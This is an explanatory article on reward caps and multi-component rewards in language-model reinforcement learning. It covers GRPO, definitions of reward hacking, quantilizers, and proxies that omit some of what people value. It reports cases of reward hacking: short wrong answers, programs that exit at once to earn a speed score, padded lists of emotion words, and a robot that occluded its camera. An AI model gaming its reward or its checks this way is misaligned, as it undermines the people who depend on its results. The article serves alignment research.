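# Reward caps and the exploitation of uncapped parts of an objective

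## Rewards with several components, and how they are exploited

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the *reward*. Designers of language models now often build the reward from several scores, or *reward components*, and the combined reward can encourage unwanted behaviour even when each component looks sensible. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small language model for correct answers to maths problems and for answers under 200 tokens (the word fragments such models read and write), and the model ended up giving short, wrong answers.

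A common precaution against over-pursuit is a *reward cap*, an upper limit on the value of a reward or one of its components. But a cap limits only the component it applies to, and training can shift towards increasing the uncapped ones. The brevity score in the example was already capped, since an answer of eight tokens scored no higher than one of 199. The way rewards change behaviour helps explain why this cap did not help.

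### From reward to behaviour

A *policy* is the learned rule that maps a situation, or for a language model a prompt, to behaviour. It usually assigns probabilities to many possible responses, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain the basic setup with the example of a household robot. The robot receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The owner wants a clean house with everything in its place, which is the *true objective*. Nobody can compute this directly, so the designer rewards something measurable, such as a reduction in visible clutter. A robot could do very well on this *proxy reward* by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. Theoretical papers write the true objective as a second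 reward function, the *true reward*, which is unavailable during training.

For language models, the scores come from two kinds of source. A *reward model* is a separate network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which one they would prefer. It can score qualities such as tone that no program can check, but it can be badly wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. A *verifiable reward* comes from a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives unit tests and exact-match checks as examples. The reward is often 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

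In one round of training, the policy produces some outputs, the judge scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with a baseline. The result is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes an output more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, with larger advantages producing larger changes. Because the update depends on how the score compares with the baseline, and not on whether the output is good in absolute terms, a poor answer can become more probable if it scores above the baseline.

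Algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. It also clips each update, so that one batch of outputs cannot move the policy very far. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, keeps the clipping and drops the critic. That saves a good deal of computation, as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

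$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_G}{s_G}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\mu_G$ is the mean reward in the group and $s_G$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage $A_i$ is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the output beats the group mean, and it is negative if the output falls short of the mean.

If every output in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of two, where rewards of 0 and 1 produce advantages of about −0.71 and +0.71, and so do rewards of 0 and 2. Some later variants leave out the division, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this gives less weight to questions on which only a few sampled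 answers were right, and the model may have the most to learn from those questions.

Training usually also includes a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The penalty applies to the whole distribution of outputs, regardless of which reward component causes the shift.

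### Adding the components together

The usual way to combine components is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

Each $r$ is a component and each $w$ is the weight the designer gives it. Designers use several components because no single score captures everything people want. A user may care about accuracy, safety, coherence and cost. Designers also add components to restrain side effects. For example, training *RecGPT-Mobile-V2*, a model that generates queries, on quality alone raised its quality score from 65.5% to 73.2% but also lengthened its median written reasoning from 52 to 62 tokens, which slows every request (*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, 2026). Sometimes extra components help learning get started. A model that never solves the problem scores zero on every attempt, so it doesn't learn under GRPO. Verma recommends giving partial credit when the reward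 is stuck at zero.

These sums can have many terms. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small language models to use tools, adds four components with weights from 2.0 for the outcome down to 0.25, and subtracts a penalty for excess length. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) combines thirty-four scores and penalties in one reward.

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) describes maths training in which a correct final answer adds 2.0 points to the reward. Five other components, for things like correct tags and a non-empty reasoning section, together add 1.7, so a wrong answer that satisfies all five can score 1.7 out of a possible 3.7. In the same paper's training on code, passing all the tests adds 1.0 and the remaining components can add as much as 2.1. These totals follow from the reward design and are not evidence that the models exploited it.

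The GRPO formula suggests why a policy might learn the easier component of a reward first. Suppose an answer gets 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being short, and the policy produces one answer of each kind, which are correct and short (2 points), correct and long (1), wrong and short (1), and wrong and long (0). The mean is 1, so the long correct answer and the short wrong one both get an advantage of zero. Now take a problem that the model cannot yet solve, and suppose that two of its four wrong answers are short. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +0.87 for each short answer and −0.87 for each long one. The rewards differ only because of length, so the update reinforces only brevity. Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.1 does not change these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

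This is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found in practice, that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. The toy calculation somewhat overstates the point, because in groups that contain correct answers the weights matter, and larger weight differences can partly make up for the difference in difficulty.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

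*Reward hacking* usually means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers or bypasses the true objective. Defining it exactly is difficult, and two attempts have had some influence.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat it as a relation between two reward functions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward a policy $\pi$ can expect under the first function and $J_2(\pi)$ for its total under the second. The pair is *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

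$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If the first function is the proxy and the second is the true reward, then switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ increases the proxy reward and decreases the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks one cleaning plan above another that is truly better. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. Roughly, a proxy can safely omit components if their combined value is no greater than that of any single component it keeps.

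Hardly any proxy in real use would meet this standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the set includes every policy, even randomising ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equal. But a pair is hackable if even one bad swap between policies exists, and training may never lead to that swap. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

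Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that the standard is too restrictive to be useful. They also want to exclude rewards that were never sensible proxies. Rewarding the exact opposite of the true objective, for example, would produce terrible behaviour, but nobody would call that hacking. So they start from a *reference policy* (the paper calls it the base policy), which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy, or the behaviour from which a reward model learned. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

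One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of human drivers. The true objective is a low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving. When trained to maximise average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway ran freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. In all five of their environments, unrestrained training on the proxy left the true reward below that of the reference policy. One of the five was a language model trained against a small reward model, with a larger and more robust reward model standing in for the true reward. The larger model scored the reference policy at 16.37, the unrestrained policy at 9.16, and a policy trained with a well-tuned KL penalty at 16.81. Because these scores come from a learned model, they are weaker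 evidence of what people would think of the text than the traffic result is of the effect on commuting.

The two definitions disagree about a run in which the true reward rises, peaks and then falls, but ends above its starting point. If the proxy was still rising during the fall, the peak and final policies form the kind of pair that Skalse and colleagues describe. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no hacking has occurred, because the final policy still beats the reference. Their definition is easier to apply to an experiment because anyone can measure the baseline, but it may be too lenient for a designer who has lost half the gains of training.

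### Three routes of exploitation

One way to exploit such a reward is to pursue a single component too far. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions shown in recordings, using a metric that ignored synonyms. The metric did not penalize extra words, and each one improved the odds of a match, so the model produced long lists of emotion words. RecGPT-Mobile-V2 shows that this kind of exploitation can look like success early in training. With a plain length penalty added to the reward, median reasoning fell to 6 tokens while quality stood at 72.8%, close to the best result without the penalty and with far fewer tokens. As training continued, the share of outputs with any written reasoning dropped from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality fell to 64.8%, slightly below the 65.5% baseline.

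Optimisation can also shift from one component to another. The model in the opening example sacrificed correctness for brevity, which was easier to achieve. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports the general pattern, in which GRPO with several objectives improves one of them at the expense of the rest. This is hard to detect because the total reward keeps rising. Verma describes a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. For this reason, Verma's first check when reward rises and test results fall is to look at the components separately. A cap can also cause this shift, because once a component stops rewarding improvement, the model can gain more reward only from the others.

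A system can also get a component's full score by a method nobody intended. Li and colleagues saw this in program-writing tasks that rewarded fast execution, where models learned to write programs that exited immediately without solving the problem. Skalse and colleagues mention an older case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model scored this as a successful grasp.

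A single run can combine these routes. The program that exits immediately earns its speed reward by an unintended method and also sacrifices correctness for speed. The distinction still matters when considering a cap. Capping the number of emotion words that earn credit would address the long lists fairly directly, but capping the speed reward would do little about the empty programs, because they would still earn the maximum allowed.

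## What a reward cap is, and how it differs from other limits

Designers can cap a reward in several ways, which differ in how much incentive remains above the limit. The simplest is a hard ceiling. If $r$ is the raw score and $c$ is the limit, the learner receives

$$\min(r, c).$$

Below $c$, an extra point of raw score adds a point of reward. Above $c$, it adds nothing. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested ceilings of this kind, including one at 5, on the output of a reward model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training against such a model.)

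Suppose a reward model scores four answers to the same prompt at 3, 5, 8 and 20. Without a cap, GRPO assigns them advantages of about −0.79, −0.53, −0.13 and +1.44, so the update reinforces only the answer with the extreme score. With a cap of 5, the rewards become 3, 5, 5 and 5 and the advantages become −1.5, +0.5, +0.5 and +0.5, so training favours the last three answers equally. The cap removes most of the influence of the 20, which helps if that score was an error but discards useful information if the answer really was that good.

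Two-sided clipping adds a floor $a$ to the ceiling, which is now $b$:

$$\text{clip}(r, a, b) = \max(a, \min(r, b)).$$

The floor keeps one terrible score from dominating an update, but a policy whose outputs all score below the floor gets no credit for improving. Fu and colleagues also tested limits set one standard deviation above and below the running mean of the rewards, so the limits move during training. If the mean rises from 2 to 10 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the ceiling rises from 3 to 11 and the floor from 1 to 9. A raw score of 8 would get the maximum reward early in training and the minimum later, so the ceiling acts as a cap only in the short run.

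A sigmoid squashes scores into the range between 0 and 1. In the version that Fu and colleagues propose, the designer first subtracts the score of a reference answer:

$$\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Moving from level with the reference to one point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, while moving from four points above to five adds only 0.011. The incentive shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. The comparison also includes a log-sigmoid, which has a soft upper limit and no lower limit.

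GRPO can undo much of a soft cap by magnifying this remaining incentive. If a group consists of two answers that score four and five points above the reference, their rewards are 0.982 and 0.993. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. A hard ceiling below both scores would give both answers an advantage of zero. Implementations that add a constant to the divisor weaken the magnification when the differences are tiny.

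Finally, a threshold reward is 1 if the score reaches $c$ and 0 otherwise. The brevity reward in the earlier maths example was a threshold reward. The reward doesn't increase as the score gets closer to $c$ or goes beyond it. But because the policy's outputs vary, training can still increase the probability of reaching $c$.

The table shows the reward each form gives for four raw scores. The upper limit or threshold is 5, the floor is 0, and the sigmoid's reference answer scores 3.

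| Form | Raw score −4 | Raw score 3 | Raw score 8 | Raw score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | −4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Two-sided clip | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Sigmoid | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.993 | just under 1 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Caps on a step, a component or an episode

A cap's effect also depends on what it applies to. Reinforcement learning normally maximises the expected sum of rewards over an *episode*, meaning one complete attempt at the task. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write this objective as

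$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

For a language model, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text written so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and $H$ is the maximum length of the response.

A cap of 1 on each step's reward doesn't cap the episode total at 1. The total can still reach 50 in an episode of 50 steps, or 500 in one of 500. If every step gives the maximum reward, the policy can increase the total by making the episode longer. A cap on the total itself, $\min(\sum_t r_t, 1)$, limits it to 1 however long the episode lasts. Some systems discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at each successive step by another factor of $\gamma$, a number below 1. A per-step cap of 1 then limits the discounted total to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

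For language models, whether a per-step cap limits the total reward depends on how often the judge gives a score. Pan and colleagues distinguish outcome-level rewards, which score the finished response, from rewards for each reasoning step or each token. A per-step cap is the same as an episode cap when there is a single score at the end, but if each reasoning step is scored, a policy could collect ten times as much reward by spreading five steps of argument over fifty, even if no step can earn more than 1.

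The designer must also choose between capping each component separately and capping their sum. A cap on the sum lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. Suppose accuracy and style are each capped at 1. A policy can then earn 2 points only by reaching both caps. If the designer instead caps only the sum at 2, a style score of 2 earns the full reward even when the accuracy score is zero.

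### Other limits used in training

Several other devices keep numbers small or hold the policy back, and it is easy to mistake them for caps. Rescaling is the most common. Subtracting the mean $\mu$ and dividing by the standard deviation $s$ gives a reward of $(r - \mu)/s$. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, a score of 100 becomes 20 and a score of 200 becomes 40, so there is no upper bound. Another method, min-max rescaling, does keep rewards between 0 and 1:

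$$\frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}.$$

But here $r_{\max}$ is the highest score seen so far. When the policy beats it, $r_{\max}$ rises to the new score, which receives a reward of 1. Within a batch, a higher score always receives a higher reward.

PPO's clipping limits the size of an update. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio $\rho$ between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that produced the sample. It then maximises

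$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2 and a positive advantage, a token that had a probability of 0.10 brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.12. The next round starts from the new policy, though, so the same token can then rise to 0.144. After ten such rounds it could reach about 0.62. The clip slows the policy down, but the reward is as large as before and so is the distance that the policy can eventually travel.

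A KL penalty does limit that distance, by charging for it. In the form that Fu and colleagues write out, the total reward for a response $y$ is

$$r(y) - \eta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\eta$ sets the size of the charge. With $\eta$ at 0.1, making a response a hundred times more likely than it was under the reference model costs about 0.46 points of reward each time the policy produces it. That may be enough to stop the policy pursuing a small gain. It will not stop it pursuing a response that a faulty reward model scores 10 points above the rest.

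A constraint on a cost is different again. The designer asks for the highest reward $R$ such that some cost $C$ stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

A delivery robot might be allowed to use up to 10 kilowatt-hours a day. If using more energy always makes deliveries slightly faster, the best policy uses all 10, because the robot has no reason to economise below the limit. Exceeding this limit is a violation, whereas exceeding a reward cap during training brings no penalty and no extra reward.

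### When changing a reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Some changes to a reward, such as doubling it everywhere, don't affect which policy is best. The same is true of some kinds of *reward shaping*, which means giving a system extra reward for progress to help it learn, but shaping can also go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A tighter limit on the reward per step would not have removed the problem, because the agent could earn the reward again on every lap.

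Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an additional

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Their theorem says that every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The reason is that the potentials cancel over an episode. The potential gained on entering a state is the potential subtracted on leaving it, so

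$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

(This holds if later rewards are discounted and the potentials are bounded, or if every episode ends in a state with a potential of zero.) The sum depends only on the starting state $s_0$, which the policy cannot change, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking does not change. In Klassen's worked version of the bicycle problem, each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3 and each step back subtracts 3, so a full circle earns no net bonus.

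Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of additional reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended this result by identifying every reward change that preserves the optimal policies of a particular task.

Unlike these harmless changes, a cap can change which option is best. Suppose the choice is between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 12 or 0. The gamble has an expected reward of 6, so it is better. If the reward is capped at 6, the certain option still gives 5, but the gamble gives 6 or 0, for an expected reward of 3, so the certain option becomes better. Any cap below 10 has this effect. Potential-based shaping could not cause this switch, because it would add the same amount to the expected value of both options.

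The example depends on chance. When every option leads to a known total reward, a cap on that total can make two options tie but cannot make the worse one score higher. When outcomes are uncertain, a cap changes the value of gambles and favours options that reliably reach a moderate reward. The designer may want this if very high scores are usually mistakes.

### Does a capped system stop when it has enough?

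A reward cap limits how much reward a system can receive, but it doesn't necessarily make the system stop once its job is done. Most plans have some chance of falling short of the cap, so the system can still raise its expected reward by making success more likely. Suppose a cleaning robot gets 1 point for a clean kitchen and can never earn more. One plan works 99% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.99. A second plan adds another inspection of every surface and locks the door so that nobody can come in and spill something. It works 99.9% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.999. A robot that maximises its expected reward will choose the second plan, even though the gain is only 0.009, because the reward includes no penalty for the extra inspection or the locked door.

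A small penalty for effort can change which plan scores higher. The robot does better with the first plan if the extra precautions carry a penalty of 0.02 points, but still does better with the second if the penalty is 0.005. The designer now has to set a penalty for effort and for everything else the precautions might use up, such as other people's access to the kitchen.

Real training only approximates this kind of maximisation. Suppose a policy trained with GRPO already earns a pass/fail reward 99% of the time, and the algorithm samples eight outputs for each prompt. If the chance of success is the same for every prompt, about 92% of the groups will contain eight successes and produce no update. In a group with seven successes and one failure, the failure gets an advantage of about −2.47. As the policy improves, updates that discourage failure become rarer, but each one still pushes the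 policy strongly towards making success more certain.

Stopping at "good enough" fits *satisficing* better. The economist Herbert Simon introduced this word in the 1950s for decisions in which people search through their options and take the first one that meets some standard. A satisficing robot that required a 95% chance of a clean kitchen would accept the 99% plan if it found that plan first, and would not keep looking for the 99.9% plan.

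A satisficing rule doesn't settle which acceptable option the system takes, so the result can depend on the order in which it considers them. And if the standard applies to *expected* reward, an option that will probably fail can still meet it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of earning 9,000 has an expected reward of 9, which satisfies a target of 9. If the designer caps the reward itself at 9, the same option has an expected reward of only 0.009.

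Stuart Armstrong raised a more serious problem in 2011, in a forum post collected in GreaterWrong's *Satisficer*. He argued that a satisficer able to modify itself can easily meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser of some quantity can expect to produce at least as much of it as a satisficer in the same position. So if a satisficer has a good plan, becoming a maximiser and then carrying out the plan is also acceptable, and may take less work.

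Sometimes a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Suppose the target is an expected reward of 6, and a coin toss will lead to either a reward of 5 or a choice between taking 6 and waiting for 7. The satisficer can predict that it would take the 6, so its expected reward is 5.5, which is below the target. A maximiser would wait for the 7, which raises the expected reward to 6.

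A satisficer whose present plan already meets the target seems to have no reason to change itself. This provides little protection, because changing itself and staying the same are both good enough, and the rule does not choose between them.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise version of satisficing called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method, which Taylor published in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a *base distribution* over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

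The random choice keeps the proportions of the base distribution, so an action that people rarely take remains fairly rare. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact rule. If $D(a)$ is the base probability of action $a$, the quantilizer's probability is

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the cut-off} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it,} \end{cases}$$

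and an action exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. So no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost $C(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C] = \sum_a Q(a)\,C(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,C(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[C].$$

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times the expected cost of acting at random from the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is 100 times. Unlike a reward cap, this limit applies even to costs the designer didn't think to include in the reward. Suppose a person would take some disastrous action once in a million decisions, and a faulty reward ranks that action highest. A maximiser would take it every time, while a 0.1-quantilizer would take it at most once in 100,000 decisions.

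The same bound addresses Armstrong's point that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice. A quantilizer will seldom build one if doing so is very unusual in the base distribution. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

A KL penalty has a similar purpose. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by an amount proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$, so an output that gets an enormous reward by mistake can become enormously more likely. If a reward cap keeps all rewards between 0 and $c$, no output can become more than $e^{c/\eta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference. With $c$ at 1 and $\eta$ at 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000, a much weaker guarantee than the factor of 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer.

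The main objection to quantilizers is that how well they work depends on the base distribution. If ordinary actions already carry a risk of disaster, ten times that risk may be unacceptable. If the top 10% of actions are mostly ways to cheat the reward, the quantilizer will mostly cheat. The bound still holds in that case, but it only limits how much worse things get and doesn't guarantee a good result.

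MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the factors can multiply. If a harm depends on a sequence of ten decisions, and a 0.1-quantilizer makes each one separately, the harmful sequence can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as before.

Carey adds that the quantilizer's guarantee works when the part of the true objective that the reward leaves out has an upper limit, so that hidden effects can be very bad but not unboundedly good. If they can be both unboundedly good and unboundedly bad, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. If they can be unboundedly good but only moderately bad, either imitation or ordinary maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

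Carey tested the method in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey's true objective penalised. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human games from sets of 901, 3,835 and 380.

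In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved more of the true objective than systems trained to maximise the flawed reward. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than simple imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, while these systems had only a sample of human games to learn from and could only approximate the best of them.

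## Why optimisation moves to what the cap leaves free

A component that has reached its cap is *saturated*, so further improvement in it earns nothing. A *free component* is one without a cap, or an aspect of behaviour that the reward doesn't measure at all. *Displacement* is the movement of optimisation from a saturated component to a free one. The argument that a cap will cause harmful displacement has four premises:

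1. The policy has to divide something limited, such as effort, time or the tokens in an answer, between the components.
2. The cap binds, meaning that the policy would have gone beyond it if further improvement had paid.
3. Some free component still pays, or can at least vary without any loss of reward.
4. Pursuing the free component reduces true value.

When resources are limited and a cap is binding, optimisation shifts to whatever else still earns reward. Whether the shift does harm depends on how that alternative affects the true objective. Economists have a similar theory about employees whose bonuses cover only some of their duties.

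### A worked example

Suppose a policy that writes research summaries can divide ten units of effort between detail and confident wording. The component $r_1$ gives 1 point per unit of detail, and the component $r_2$ gives 0.5 points per unit of confident wording. Without a cap, all ten units go to detail. If $r_1$ is capped at 6 points, the seventh unit of detail earns nothing, while a unit of confident wording still earns 0.5, so the policy puts six units into detail and four into confident wording.

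Now suppose that each of the first six units of detail adds 1 to the true value of the summary, and each later unit takes away 2 because it buries the useful material. Each unit of confident wording costs $h$ in true value, because it makes weak findings look strong. The true values are

$$V_{\text{uncapped}} = 6 - 2 \times 4 = -2, \qquad V_{\text{capped}} = 6 - 4h.$$

The cap helps only if $h$ is below 2. So it can still be worth having when the free component does some harm, as long as a unit of that component does less harm than a unit of excess detail.

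The level of the cap matters too. The table shows the true value for four choices of cap and three values of $h$.

| Cap on $r_1$ | $h = 0.5$ | $h = 1$ | $h = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | −4 | −18 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| None | −2 | −2 | −2 |

When $h$ is 1, a cap of 6 is better than no cap, but a cap of 3 is worse, because it takes effort away from detail that was still useful. When $h$ is 3, every cap in the table is worse than no cap.

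The reward per unit for $r_2$ doesn't affect any of these numbers, as long as it is lower than the reward per unit for $r_1$ below $r_1$'s cap. If confident wording added only 0.01 points per unit, a policy that maximised reward would still put four units into it, because those units would add nothing elsewhere. Giving a doubtful component a tiny weight may therefore keep it harmless only until the other components saturate.

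If $r_2$ is zero, every use of the last four units gives the same reward of 6. The policy might leave them unused, for a true value of 6, or keep adding detail, for a true value of −2. It might also drift into confident wording, or use the extra effort to make sure that it reaches the cap. Because the reward is the same in each case, the result depends on how the policy behaved at the start, on chance during training, and on anything else that influences the update, such as a KL penalty. With even a small penalty for effort, leaving the units unused would give the highest reward.

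### Where the argument breaks down

Components don't always compete. More careful reading might make a summary both more accurate and better organised. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with separate rewards for quality and conciseness. Under ordinary GRPO, quality rose from 7.34 to 8.71 out of 10 and conciseness from 7.35 to 9.49. The same judge model scored both training and the final test, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge, but the two scores clearly didn't have to trade off. If a free component improves along with the capped one, or is valuable in its own right, displacement can be an improvement. The worked example represents this case with a negative $h$, and at $h = -0.5$ the capped policy achieves a true value of 8.

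A cap shifts optimisation to uncapped parts of the objective only if the policy reaches it. The policy may reach the cap on easy prompts but not on hard ones, so the shift can begin in one part of the training data long before the average score gets near the cap.

Displacement also requires some part of the objective to still score outputs differently. If the capped component is the whole reward and every sampled answer reaches the cap, GRPO makes no update from that prompt. Updates on other prompts may still change the policy, but nothing on this prompt pushes it towards a particular alternative.

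A strong KL penalty can prevent displacement if the uncapped component adds only a small reward. With $\eta$ at 0.1, a bonus of 0.01 makes an output only about 1.1 times as likely as an otherwise identical output without the bonus. A bonus of 1 makes it about 22,000 times as likely, as calculated earlier.

The KL penalty also limits changes that designers want, so some designers leave it out. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to choose between a quick answer, brief reasoning and long reasoning. They set the penalty to zero because the starting model rarely produced the short responses they wanted it to learn. Training without the penalty lacks one of the main protections against displacement.

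### Objectives that leave something out

The harm from the free component is an assumption in the worked example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied when this kind of harm is unavoidable. In their model, $L$ attributes describe the state of the world, and a person values all of them. The person's utility $U$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if

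$$C(s) \le 0,$$

where the constraint function $C$ also increases with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. The robot receives a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first as the system optimises this proxy, then levels off and falls quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

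Suppose, for example, that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of them can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to its maximum of 20, where all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is then 10, but it can still rise to about 14.1, where revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the other two attributes are zero. Utility is then also about 14.1, which is less than at the start.

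Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. For any utility level $u$, if the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a *compact* set, which here means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend infinitely far in any direction, then one of those states must have the highest proxy score in the set. Starting from that state, the robot can reduce an attribute that the proxy omits and use the resources to increase one that it includes. This raises the proxy score above the set's maximum, so the states with the highest proxy scores must lie outside the set.

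Optimising the proxy completely will therefore push utility to $u$ or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the sets are compact for every $u$, this is true however low $u$ is. Conversely, if one of the sets isn't compact, at least one incomplete proxy is not guaranteed to cause harm.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the sets to be compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

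$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as an attribute grows, the sets are compact under two further conditions. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and an extra unit of any attribute must always use at least some minimum amount of resources.

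These results assume that the proxy is strictly increasing, so that every improvement in an included attribute raises the score. If the designer passes each attribute through a sigmoid, the proxy is still strictly increasing, so the theorem applies. In practice, though, the incentive may become so weak that training stops long before the worst outcome. A hard ceiling violates the assumption. If every component has a hard ceiling, and the robot can reach all of them without reducing anything the proxy omits, it can do so and stop.

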